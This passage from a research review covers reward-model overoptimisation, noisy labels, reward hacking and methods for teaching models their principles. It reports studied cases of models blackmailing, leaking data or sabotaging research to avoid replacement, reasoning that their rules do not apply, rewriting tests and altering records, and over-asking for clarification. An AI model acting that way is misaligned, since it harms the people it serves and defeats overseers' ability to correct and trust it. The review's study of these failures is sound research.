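Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a developer has $M$ comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true reward is at most

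$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithmic term, the data cannot support any further gain, and more optimisation brings only risk. The logarithm grows very slowly. If we ignore the constants, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the attainable gain by only about 41 per cent.

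The team tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gain closely followed the square root of $\log M$. For the smallest reward model, the square root explained 99.2 per cent of the variation and $\log M$ itself explained 99.0 per cent, which barely separates the two, but the square root's advantage was clearer for the larger models. Both fit far better than $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. The pattern also held, a little less closely, when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

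Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy. They also used a gold model in place of people, as in 2022, so the formula can't be used to estimate how many comparisons it takes to correct a misunderstanding that all the raters share.

Overoptimisation also occurs in direct preference training, which has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits direct preference training, using GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for length in the training objective did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

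### Label errors that reach the policy

The algebra shows that a bias in the labels can pass into the reward model and change the policy's odds of giving particular responses. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) traces a shift in raters' state through these steps mathematically, but notes that only experiments can establish the size of the effect.

In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on clean labels and another after reversing 30 per cent of the labels at random, then trained a policy against each. The win rate was 74.3 per cent for the clean-label policy and 48.7 per cent for the noisy-label policy. The score from a separate gold model kept improving for the clean-label policy but fell late in training for the noisy-label one.

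The second policy moved further from its starting point than the first, measured by KL divergence. If the flips had only shrunk the gaps between scores, it would have moved less. The reward model must therefore have learned something besides a weaker version of the right preferences, perhaps accidental patterns in the flipped pairs, so in this case random errors at one stage became systematic errors at the next.

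Real datasets contain unreliable labels even when nobody adds them deliberately. The same team trained a reward model on only the half of a dataset that was easiest to fit, and the resulting policy did better than one based on all the data. On harmlessness, it won 64.3 per cent of comparisons, against 40.3 per cent with the full dataset. The discarded half included clear mistakes, such as a label favouring advice on stealing a neighbour's jewellery. But pairs can also be hard to fit because they record an uncommon preference, and this method would discard those too.

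Training with verifiable rewards uses no preference labels. Instead, a program checks the policy's answer, for example to a mathematics problem, against a stored one. Several studies had reported that models learn almost as well when the stored answers are wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that at least 16 per cent of the supposedly wrong answers in one such study's dataset were right. After they removed these, models trained on the remaining wrong answers had accuracy 8 to 10 per cent lower than models trained on correct ones.

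The damage grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 per cent when a tenth were wrong to 9.8 per cent when all were. Training seems to have carried the errors through rather than compounded them. On the first attempt, even the model trained entirely on wrong answers beat the untrained model and did about as well as one rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format. But given several attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved more.

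The policy's average reward was about two and a half times as high with the wrong answers as with correct ones, so the training score did not indicate a problem. The policy could match the wrong answers easily because a language model of the same kind had produced them.

Human mistakes did similar harm. Zhu and Kang corrected a sample of 600 database questions and found errors in 62 per cent. Models trained on the original sample were 5 to 12 per cent less accurate than models trained on the corrected one. Algorithms designed for noisy rewards did not help with the mathematics data, even when only half the answers were wrong. Some of them assume that errors are equally common on every question, but real mistakes cluster on particular questions.

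### One bias at three stages

No published study seems to have followed a single error from the written principles, through the guidelines, judgments and reward model, to the finished policy. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) come closest in *Alignment Tampering*, which reports measurements from the labels, the reward model and the policy. They deliberately prepared a starting model whose better answers tended to contain an irrelevant keyword, "AI".

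An AI judge ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41 per cent of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer contained the keyword, while only the rejected answer did in 0.1 per cent. Human raters showed the same pattern. But when two answers were otherwise similar, the judge preferred the one without the keyword 79 per cent of the time, so it did not favour the word itself.

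The reward model trained on these labels did the opposite. Because of an accidental association in the labels, it gave the higher score to the answer containing the keyword 77 per cent of the time when the answers were similar. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of responses containing the keyword from about 19 per cent to nearly all.

The size of the effect depends on the unusual starting model. When Hahm and colleagues used the same biased labels to train two ordinary models, the keyword's share rose from 10 to 21 per cent in one and from 11 to 15 per cent in the other. When they made answers with and without the keyword equally good, the keyword did not spread.

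A sound reward model was not enough to stop the keyword from spreading. Four independent reward models scored answers with the keyword lower than otherwise similar answers without it, but using any of them to choose the best of several responses still made the keyword more common. This happened because the prepared model's answers with the keyword were better on average ($m_1 > m_0$ in Shapira and colleagues' terms), even though the keyword itself earned no reward.

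### Why a more accurate reward model can teach less

A policy can learn very slowly from a reward model that ranks responses correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. If the pilot sentence scores 0.51 and the blunt claim 0.50, training pushes the policy only very slightly towards the better answer.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this separation by the reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn from the policy. The paper proves that, as the variance shrinks, the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power $-1/3$. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer, however accurate the reward model is.

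Multiplying every score by a constant above one would raise the variance, and the experiments correct for differences in scale. A harder case is a reward model that spreads out the scores of responses the policy never gives but bunches together the scores of those it usually gives. One policy can therefore learn quickly from a reward model that barely improves another. This may partly explain why, in Malik and colleagues' tests, high-scoring reward models often failed with policies built on a different starting model.

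In the main experiment, the team trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several reward models. One ranked every pair exactly as the gold model did, but the team had moved its scores closer together. Training against it raised the gold score much more slowly than training against reward models that ranked only about two-thirds of the policy's responses correctly. Early in training, some of these imperfect reward models worked better than the gold model.

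| Property of the reward model | Correlation with gain in gold score after one pass |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' responses | −0.51 |
| Variance and accuracy combined | 0.94 |

The negative correlations are due in large part to the squeezed reward model, which the team built to illustrate the point. The comparison also covers only a handful of reward models. Accuracy matters more as training goes on. With imperfect reward models, the gold score levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. One public reward model produced the highest variance for every policy and the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the gold score did not rise to match.

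Accuracy largely determines whether training moves the policy in the right direction, and variance determines how fast it moves. Low variance also slows the policy's learning of the reward model's mistakes, so a developer who widens the gaps between scores without improving the ranking will reach overoptimisation sooner. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-$n$ sampling, where only the order of the scores matters.

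### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

Wang and colleagues explain such failures with the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, which combines compression, optimisation and mutual adaptation between policy and evaluator. They suppose that the true objective depends on a rich set of features $z$, including truthfulness, tone and safety, so that $r^{\star} = f(z)$. The evaluator computes a simpler function, $e = C(z)$, and its blind spots are the differences between responses that matter to people but that $C$ ignores.

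The hypothesis also includes a classification of reward hacking by target. The policy may exploit surface features such as length, invent reasoning that leads to an acceptable answer, manipulate the judge, or interfere with the tests and tools that produce the score. For example, a coding agent might rewrite the tests it is supposed to pass.

Compression alone does not explain much, because the true objective $r^{\star}$ also reduces all the features to one number and gives equal scores to any two equally good responses. The effect depends on which differences the evaluator loses. If a valid proof and a fabricated one score the same, the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective leaves the odds between them as they were in the reference model. For the fabricated proof to gain ground, the evaluator must score it higher, or the policy must find it more easily in training. Wang and colleagues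 rely on the second possibility when they argue that high scores are easier to reach in the evaluator's blind spots.

The hypothesis also predicts that reward hacking gets worse as models become more capable. The 2022 experiments give little support for this. A policy with 6 billion parameters showed almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores as one with 1.2 billion, and its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. But the comparison covers only two small models, neither capable of deliberately manipulating a judge, so the prediction may still hold for current models. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for models capable of such manipulation.

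A direct test would hold the policy and the amount of optimisation fixed and vary only how much the evaluator can see. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's work on persuasive wrong answers came close to this by comparing full and shortened passages. Accuracy rose with the full passages and stayed around chance with the shortened ones. But shortening the passages also removed information the policy needed to answer.

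For now, the hypothesis is more useful for classifying remedies than for predicting results. It separates attempts to give the evaluator more information from attempts to limit optimisation. It also applies to verifiable rewards, since a program that checks only the final answer does not check how the policy reached it. Unlike the formula from Aouad and colleagues, the hypothesis does not estimate how much optimisation is too much.

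### What the KL penalty can do

The KL penalty is the usual safeguard at this link, and its protection depends on how far it lets the policy move. The argument Aouad and colleagues use to bound gains also bounds losses. If true quality is normally distributed among the reference model's responses, with standard deviation $\sigma$, a policy at a KL divergence of $K$ can lose at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ on average. At $K = 0.02$, that is a fifth of a standard deviation. At $K = 55$, the peak in the worked example, the bound is more than ten standard deviations, which is too loose to offer any protection.

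Experimental results differ on whether the penalty improves training or only has the same effect as stopping it early. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty. The penalty made the policy stop sooner, which the developer could also have done by ending training early. Gao and colleagues add that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. But in Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model test, a well-chosen penalty turned a large loss of true reward into a small gain.

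Training without a penalty tied to the reference model can be unstable. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested an objective that rewards varied output instead of closeness to the reference model. At similar KL divergences, a model with 2.8 billion parameters overoptimised severely, while models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion did not collapse straight away. With the ordinary KL penalty, training stayed stable. Developers therefore can't safely rely on a KL limit taken from another model or method. When errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach a very high but worthless score even with a tiny divergence.

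### When to stop

Early stopping requires some measure of true quality, because the reward model's score keeps rising after true quality peaks. The 2022 formulas suggest that a developer who is unsure where the peak lies should err towards stopping early. Stopping reinforcement learning at half the best distance $d$ keeps 85 per cent of the peak gain, while going to twice the best distance keeps 61 per cent. For best-of-$n$, the figures are 75 per cent and zero.

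A single stopping point is also a compromise between traits. In the sycophancy example, agreement begins to spread at a penalty weight where other qualities might still be improving. Shapira and colleagues propose a more selective remedy that subtracts just enough reward from agreeing responses to keep sycophancy from rising above its starting level, and otherwise changes the trained policy as little as possible. This works only for a trait the developer has already identified and can detect.

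### Combining reward models

Developers can also combine several reward models, so that a response needs high scores from all or most of them. Razin and colleagues point out that combining models also helps by making it less likely that the policy's responses receive nearly identical scores. But as with human raters, averaging removes only the errors that the models do not share, and reward models trained on the same labels share many errors.

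In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, averaging the weights of several reward models did not stop the keyword from spreading to all of the policy's responses. Two other methods designed to resist reward hacking limited it to 59 and 67 per cent of responses, but the policies improved much less. Their win rates against the starting model reached 64 and 70 per cent, compared with over 90 per cent for the policy trained with the averaged reward model.

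Zhang, Jing and colleagues got better results by having two reward models filter each other's training data. Each model selects the pairs it fits easily, and the other trains on those. On the original RewardBench, one of the two models scored 77.6 per cent, compared with 68.8 for a plain ensemble of two and 66.5 for a single reward model. With 40 per cent of labels reversed, it still scored 74.4 per cent. A reward model that filtered its own data did less well, probably because it kept the pairs that agreed with its existing mistakes.

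This filter suits random errors, which are hard to fit because they follow no pattern. A preference that most raters share, such as one for confident claims, is easy to fit, so both reward models would probably pass the pairs it affects as reliable.

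## Teaching the principles to the policy directly

Reward scores don't include reasons, so a policy trained on them has to infer the developer's principles from thousands of scored responses. Developers can instead train the policy on the text of the principles, or on material that explains them, and rely less on judges and reward models.

### Deliberative alignment

*Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes an early version of this approach, which OpenAI used for its o-series models. These models write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI first trained a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gave the model safety-related prompts with the relevant policies, and collected the model's reasoning and answers. A reward model that could read the policies filtered out poor examples. OpenAI then deleted the policies from the prompts and trained the model to produce the same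 reasoning and answers, so the model had to learn what the policies contained. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the same reward model scored the answers.

In one example, a user asks in a simple cipher how to take payments for a website without the police tracing them. The model decodes the message, recalls the principles on helping people break the law, and refuses. In Constitutional AI, by contrast, only the judge reads the principles when labelling pairs of responses, and the policy learns from the labels.

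OpenAI reported that its o1 model was better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. But o1 was also a stronger reasoner, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of teaching it the policies. The method still depends on a reward model, which selects the training examples and scores the final answers. If the reward model misapplies a policy, the model being trained will learn from examples that share the mistake.

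The model that writes the examples matters too. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) studies a variant in which a stronger reasoning model teaches a weaker one and reports that larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses to the training prompts.

### Model spec midtraining

Model spec midtraining introduces the principles earlier, before the model has learned to be a chatbot. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, set out the procedure:

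1. The developer writes a spec that states how the model should behave and why.
2. A language model writes a large and varied collection of documents that discuss the spec.
3. The developer takes a pretrained model and continues its pretraining on these documents.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on example conversations that follow the spec.

The documents are included because example conversations usually fit several principles at once, and a model that learns the wrong one will behave incorrectly in new situations.

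Li and colleagues demonstrated this with conversations in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Either a taste for affordable things or a taste for American things would explain these preferences. The team wrote two specs with the same cheese preferences, one explaining them by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They midtrained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each on documents about a different spec, and then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations.

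The two models generalised differently. When asked about art, transport and fashion, the first preferred cheaper items. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Because the fine-tuning was identical, the difference must have come from the documents.

Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of what happened. If $A$ and $B$ are two explanations for the examples $D$, then

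$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\cdot\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}$$

When both explanations predict the cheese preferences equally well, the last fraction is 1, so the examples don't change the odds set by the documents. A neural network does not follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the formula is a useful guide to when documents should matter most.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, approximately reproduced the cheese experiment on six models. They wanted to know whether the conversations bring out a value that the documents supplied, or whether the documents simply make the model more pro-American by themselves. They calculated

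$$\big(T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{cheese}}\big) - \big(T_{\text{documents}} - T_{\text{neither}}\big)$$

where each $T$ is the strength of the value after the training named in the subscript. A positive result means that the documents have more effect when the cheese conversations follow them. Of twelve results (two values in six models), six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. In the Llama model, the figure was 0.16 for pro-American values and −0.04 for affordability. Three of the six models trained on the documents about America expressed stronger pro-American views without the cheese conversations than with them. Each result comes from a single training run, and Baines and colleagues had to recreate some of the original materials, but the cheese result is evidently less general than it first appeared.

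### Agents that face replacement

The method did better in a more realistic test of agentic misalignment, Anthropic's term for harmful actions that a model takes to protect itself or its goals. In the test, a model handling a company's email learns that the company may replace it and can try to prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking confidential data. Li and colleagues wrote a spec that explains how fear of termination can distort judgment and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The example conversations were short and involved no such situation.

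| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5 32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

The middle row follows the imitation stage of deliberative alignment but leaves out its reinforcement learning, so it tests only part of OpenAI's method. Baines and colleagues tested the released versions of the models in the last row and got similar results of 3 and 11 per cent.

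The documents mostly made the example conversations more efficient. Without the documents, Li and colleagues needed 10 to 60 times as many conversations to get similar results. With very large numbers of conversations that included reasoning, the Qwen3 model did about as well without the documents as with them, though both versions were so close to zero that they were hard to tell apart on the test.

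Li and colleagues also used the method to compare ways of writing a spec. One version stated five rules without explanation, another explained the values behind each rule, and a third added more detailed rules until it was as long as the second. Both longer versions reduced harmful actions. Explanations worked better against "policy misuse", in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify breaking it. In Qwen2.5, explanations cut the rate of policy misuse from 20 to 2 per cent, while the extra rules cut it to 12 per cent. This supports stating each rule's purpose alongside it.

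### Changing one step at a time

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tackled the same failure at Anthropic by changing individual steps in making training data. In their main experiments, they gave Claude Sonnet 4 opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Before the extra training, the model took these opportunities 22 per cent of the time on average.

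The team first generated scenarios with the same structure as the test, had Claude respond, and used an AI judge to keep about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude did nothing wrong. Training on these reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the team instead selected transcripts with Anthropic's preference model, the reward model it used for RLHF, the result was worse.

Next, the team gave Claude extra guidance while it wrote the responses, such as advice to admit uncertainty and oppose deception, and removed the guidance before training. The best version lowered the rate to about 3 per cent. Claude behaved well in both sets of transcripts, so a judge checking only its actions would have passed them all. But Claude reasoned about ethics more often when it had the guidance, and tended to ignore the harmful option when it didn't.

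Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model failed because, like Claude itself, it was poor at judging proper behaviour in these situations. If so, the filter's errors tended to match those of the model it was supposed to improve.

They then tried data much less like the test. In it, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, so the assistant never has to decide whether to do something harmful itself. Claude drafted and revised each prompt, then wrote a response with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Finally, a new instance of Claude rewrote the response after comparing it with the constitution.

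| Training data | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, filtered by an AI judge | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, responses written with guidance | about 3% |
| The same method with nearly three times the data | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | about 1% |
| Ethical advice, without revising the prompts | 2% |
| Ethical advice, without rewriting the responses | 19% |

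Training on 3 million tokens of advice data matched the results of training on 85 million tokens of scenarios like the test. Nearly all of the benefit depended on the final rewrite. The first drafts were already written with help from the constitution, yet training on them barely improved the model. In this pipeline, checking a late stage against the constitution reduced divergence far more than supplying the constitution once at the start.

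Training on near-copies of a test can also make the test a poor measure of general behaviour. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the blackmail test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios.

### Falling back on the pretraining prior

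Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the original blackmail. Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, training for other abilities might have encouraged it, or the safety training might not have covered such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They concluded that the third explanation was largely responsible. Nearly all the data used to train Claude 4 to be helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat without agent tools. When given an agentic task, the model apparently treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI might in science fiction.

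Several findings fit this account. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI another name, as though part of its safety training applied only to "Claude". Training a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misalignment significantly, although the team had not aimed the stories at blackmail or the other test scenarios. A larger set of stories and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Even adding descriptions of unused tools to ordinary safety chats helped reinforcement learning reduce misaligned behaviour faster.

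Chats without tools are nearly as likely under "always behave well" as under "behave well in chats", so by Bayes' rule they barely change the odds between the two. What an agent does then depends on the prior. But a remedy can work without addressing the original cause, so although the stories show that the prior affects blackmail, they don't rule out some contribution from the other two explanations.

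The same diagnosis applies to the software owner's request. If safety training contains many medical and political questions but no advertising copy, the policy may write copy like the advertisements in its pretraining data. Reward models can inherit leanings from pretraining too, so they may not correct the result.

### What survives reinforcement learning

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the effect of the documents lasts through reinforcement learning. They trained several versions of a small Claude model, some of which had already been trained on the documents, with rewards for harmless behaviour. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage and continued to improve. But the rewards favoured the same behaviour as the documents, so this was a fairly easy test.

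The documents' effect faded when later training was unrelated to them. For OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, and another copy on the same number about AIs that behave badly. They then trained both copies to reason about mathematics and code. The copies still differed on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents. On realistic chats and agent tasks, they showed no consistent difference, and on one benchmark the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour did better.

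This result is less contradictory than it seems. OpenAI's documents showed AIs making good or bad choices rather than teaching a spec, and the team deliberately left out safety training. Li and colleagues had also found that documents alone were far less effective than documents followed by examples.

Later training that opposes the documents can outweigh them. Baines and colleagues invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both approaches led to the same choice. When the two approaches conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. After the team replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, the model followed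 the charter only 13 per cent of the time.

Those 164 examples were only 2 per cent of the data, but no others distinguished between the two approaches. If each favoured profit by odds of 1.1 to 1, then by Bayes' rule they would together shift the odds by a factor of about 6 million. Similarly, a few careless labels in favour of blunt advertising copy could outweigh a large collection of documents about honesty if no other fine-tuning examples test the same choice.

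The documents gave more protection in the replacement test. When 2 per cent of the example conversations contradicted the spec, Qwen2.5 misbehaved 31 per cent of the time if it had been trained on the documents and 65 per cent if it had not. With 20 per cent contradictory examples, the model trained on documents returned to its original rate of 67 per cent. Qwen3 returned to its original rate only when 80 per cent of the examples were contradictory.

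In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught the open model gpt-oss-20b a short constitution through documents, example answers and rewards for following it. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for breaking the constitution's rule against harm by answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Halfway through this training, the model gave harmful answers to 60 per cent of such requests, compared with 82 per cent for a version that had never learned the constitution. By the end, the two rates were about equal. Teaching a constitution without the rule against harm delayed the rise in harmful answers by about as much, so the delay did not depend on that rule.

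Explaining the rules made little difference here, unlike in Li and colleagues' study, but the explanations were odd. One constitution's reason for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. A more convincing reason might have worked better. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its rewards encourage cheating.

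### Reciting principles and following them

A model can learn what its principles are without acting on them. Kutasov and colleagues tested for this by comparing models trained on different sets of documents. Models that recalled the constitution more accurately also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less. The team took this as a sign that the models had partly internalised the constitution. But the models had also trained on different amounts of text. More documents could improve recall and behaviour separately, so the correlation is weak evidence that one leads to the other.

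Baines and colleagues found that two models described and endorsed the charter about equally well in conversation, although one followed it 90 per cent of the time and the other 13 per cent. In another experiment, a model trained with reinforcement learning sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning, used it to narrow the options, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

Khursheed and colleagues saw something similar in their models' reasoning. Before 92 per cent of its harmful answers, the model that had learned the constitution argued that its rules did not apply, for example because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The other version did so before 34 per cent of its harmful answers.

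Google DeepMind researchers found the same gap when they adapted these methods to Gemini 3 Flash in 2026. They wrote a short list of desirable traits, midtrained the model on documents describing a Gemini with those traits, and then trained it on conversations that demonstrated them. The first midtrained models could list the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. Many weeks of failed midtraining attempts also damaged the model's other abilities. Midtraining eventually improved results on most of the four safety tests, and training on the example conversations improved results on all of them.

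Even a model that seems to hold a belief may not apply it in later training. Learning to exploit flaws in tests can cause emergent misalignment, but earlier research found that telling the model in its training prompts that such exploits are acceptable can prevent this. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to deliver the same message through 56,000 documents. Their 70-billion-parameter Llama model defended the message in debate and judged its own exploits more favourably. But after it learned to exploit tests, it misbehaved more than a model that had never seen the documents.

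In the same study, documents that linked exploiting tests to a particular style of moral reasoning worked as intended. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create new associations but do not easily override those from pretraining. The study used one model and one training environment, so the distinction is tentative. If it holds, teaching a model that "Claude" avoids exaggeration should be easier than breaking a link between advertising and exaggeration that the model learned in pretraining.

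### The model that writes the documents

A pipeline without raters or a reward model still depends on how the principles are interpreted. At Anthropic, Claude chooses the types of document, writes the documents, revises them against the constitution and scores the results. Claude can consult the constitution at every stage of writing and revision, but a misreading shared by all its instances could pass every check. Where the constitution leaves a question open, the documents can contain an answer only if Claude settles on one first.

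Suppose Claude reads the constitution's remark that it "might add a caveat" as general advice. It could then write thousands of stories in which an admirable assistant adds caveats to everything. A model trained on these stories would give the software owner the pilot sentence with a paragraph of warnings, although the developers wanted something short.

Google DeepMind's team saw this kind of error when it tried to teach "appropriate agency" by generating conversations in which the model asked for clarification of vague requests. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification of everything, including "What is 1+1?". A judge that reads one example at a time cannot detect this problem, because the problem is how often the behaviour appears. The team therefore had a language model look for recurring patterns across batches of examples and then count them in a larger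 sample.

Filtering a pattern out of the training data did not fully remove it from the model. Many of the synthetic conversations opened by validating the user's emotions. After the team removed these conversations, the share of the model's responses that opened this way fell only from 26 to 20 per cent. The model's tendency to confirm a user's delusions hardly changed, so a safety test alone would not have shown the filter's effect.

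### How far the evidence reaches

Most of the favourable results come from a few related tests, and Anthropic developed both the tests and many of the training methods. Li and colleagues did their work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, supervised by its staff. Their main safety result and those of Kutasov and colleagues come from variations on one situation, in which an agent can protect itself or its goals by doing harm. By comparison, *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, an audit of finished models, divides Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements.

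Good results in that situation do not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. In a later study of simulated deployments, Anthropic found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* points out that some behaviours described in specs may have no clear test. In Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, the full combination of documents, examples and rewards did not reduce agentic misalignment, and two of the three constitutions made it somewhat more common. However, their constitutions did not specifically address self-preservation, whereas Li and colleagues had written theirs to do so.

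The more sceptical studies also have limits. They used smaller models, fictional rules or simplified training, and Baines and colleagues expect that leading companies have better methods than those they have published. None of these studies trains one policy through judges and a reward model and another through documents, using the same principles and a similar budget, with people who know the intent behind the principles comparing the results. The experiments show that documents can improve a policy's behaviour when later training supports them, but they don't measure whether the shorter chain leaves less divergence overall.

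## When models produce the feedback for their successors

A company usually uses each model it trains to help train the next one. The policy writes the responses that raters or judges compare. Earlier models write training documents and rank responses, as Anthropic says Claude does. The next judge may be the current policy with a different prompt, or a closely related model. One model's divergence can therefore enter its successor's examples, labels and judge even if nobody makes a new mistake.

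### A simple recursion

Let $D_t$ be the divergence on one trait, such as overstated claims in advertising copy, after $t$ rounds of training. Suppose each round multiplies the inherited divergence by a factor $g$ and adds an amount $u$ from new causes, such as an ambiguous guideline:

$$D_{t+1} = g\,D_t + u$$

If $g$ lies between 0 and 1, the divergence settles at $u/(1-g)$, where $D_{t+1} = D_t$. If $g$ is 1 or more and $u$ is positive, the divergence grows without limit. In the table, the first model has no divergence and each round adds one unit.

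| $g$ | After 1 round | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 7.4 | 26 | No limit |

When $g$ is below 1, the effect of the starting point fades. A model that begins with 10 units and has $g = 0.5$ falls to 6, then 4, and approaches the same 2 units as a model that began with none. But after two rounds the rows range only from 1.5 to 2.2, so a developer would struggle to tell a loop that will settle from one that won't. Real growth also has a limit, because a model cannot overstate more than 100 per cent of its claims. $g$ can also differ between traits in the same pipeline.

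$g$ depends partly on which model each round starts from. Let $\ell$ be the policy's excess log-odds for the blunt claim over the pilot sentence. Suppose the judge is a copy of the policy and scores the blunt claim $k\ell$ points higher. Exact KL-penalised training adds $k\ell/\tau$ to the log-odds of the model it starts from. If each round starts from the latest policy, the new excess is $(1 + k/\tau)\,\ell$, so $g$ is above 1 for any positive $k$. If each round restarts from the same original model, with excess $\ell_0$, the new excess is $\ell_0 + (k/\tau)\,\ell$, so $g$ is $k/\tau$. With the same judge and penalty, $k = 0.2$ and $\tau = 0.5$ give a $g$ of 1.4 in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

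### A fault that comes with quality

A policy can also influence its own labels even if the judge has no preference for the fault. In Hahm and colleagues' keyword experiment, the word "AI" spread because it appeared in the model's better answers. For prompts containing "can you", the team had fine-tuned the model on both accurate, safe answers full of the word "AI" and unhelpful, harmful answers without it. GPT-4.1 then ranked four of the model's answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst became a preference pair. Answers with "AI" had an average rank of 1.73, compared with 2.59 for the rest.

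Without the trigger phrase, choosing the best of 16 answers still raised the keyword's share from 45 to 97 per cent. Best-of-16 selection also spread nine more worrying biases, including sexism, promotion of Tesla and arguments against switching the model off. Even a slight difference in quality raised the keyword's share from 11 to 33 per cent. When the team mixed affected pairs into ordinary preference data, the bias spread once those pairs made up 5 per cent of the total.

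Hahm and colleagues then tested whether repeated rounds of RLHF would remove the keyword. In each new round, they collected answers to 2,560 new prompts from the best policy so far and added the ranked pairs to the existing data. They trained a new reward model on all the data and restarted reinforcement learning from the initial model.

| Keyword appears in | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
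|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer only | 41.21% | 28.52% | 22.48% | 18.32% | 16.88% |
| Rejected answer only | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| Both answers | 3.12% | 34.38% | 49.69% | 59.41% | 64.52% |
| Neither answer | 55.55% | 37.03% | 27.77% | 22.22% | 18.56% |

In the second and third rounds, the keyword spread as fast as in the first. It spread more slowly in the fourth and much more slowly in the fifth, but by then the answers were also improving more slowly.

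Judging by the table, the new labels corrected very little, although the result looks like damping. The shares imply that about 97 per cent of the pairs added in the second round had the keyword in both answers, so their labels carried no information about it. Among pairs where only one answer had the keyword, that answer won more than 99 per cent of the time in every round. The new data diluted the association between the keyword and quality without contradicting it. The raters would have needed good answers without the keyword to contradict it, but the policy had almost stopped writing them.

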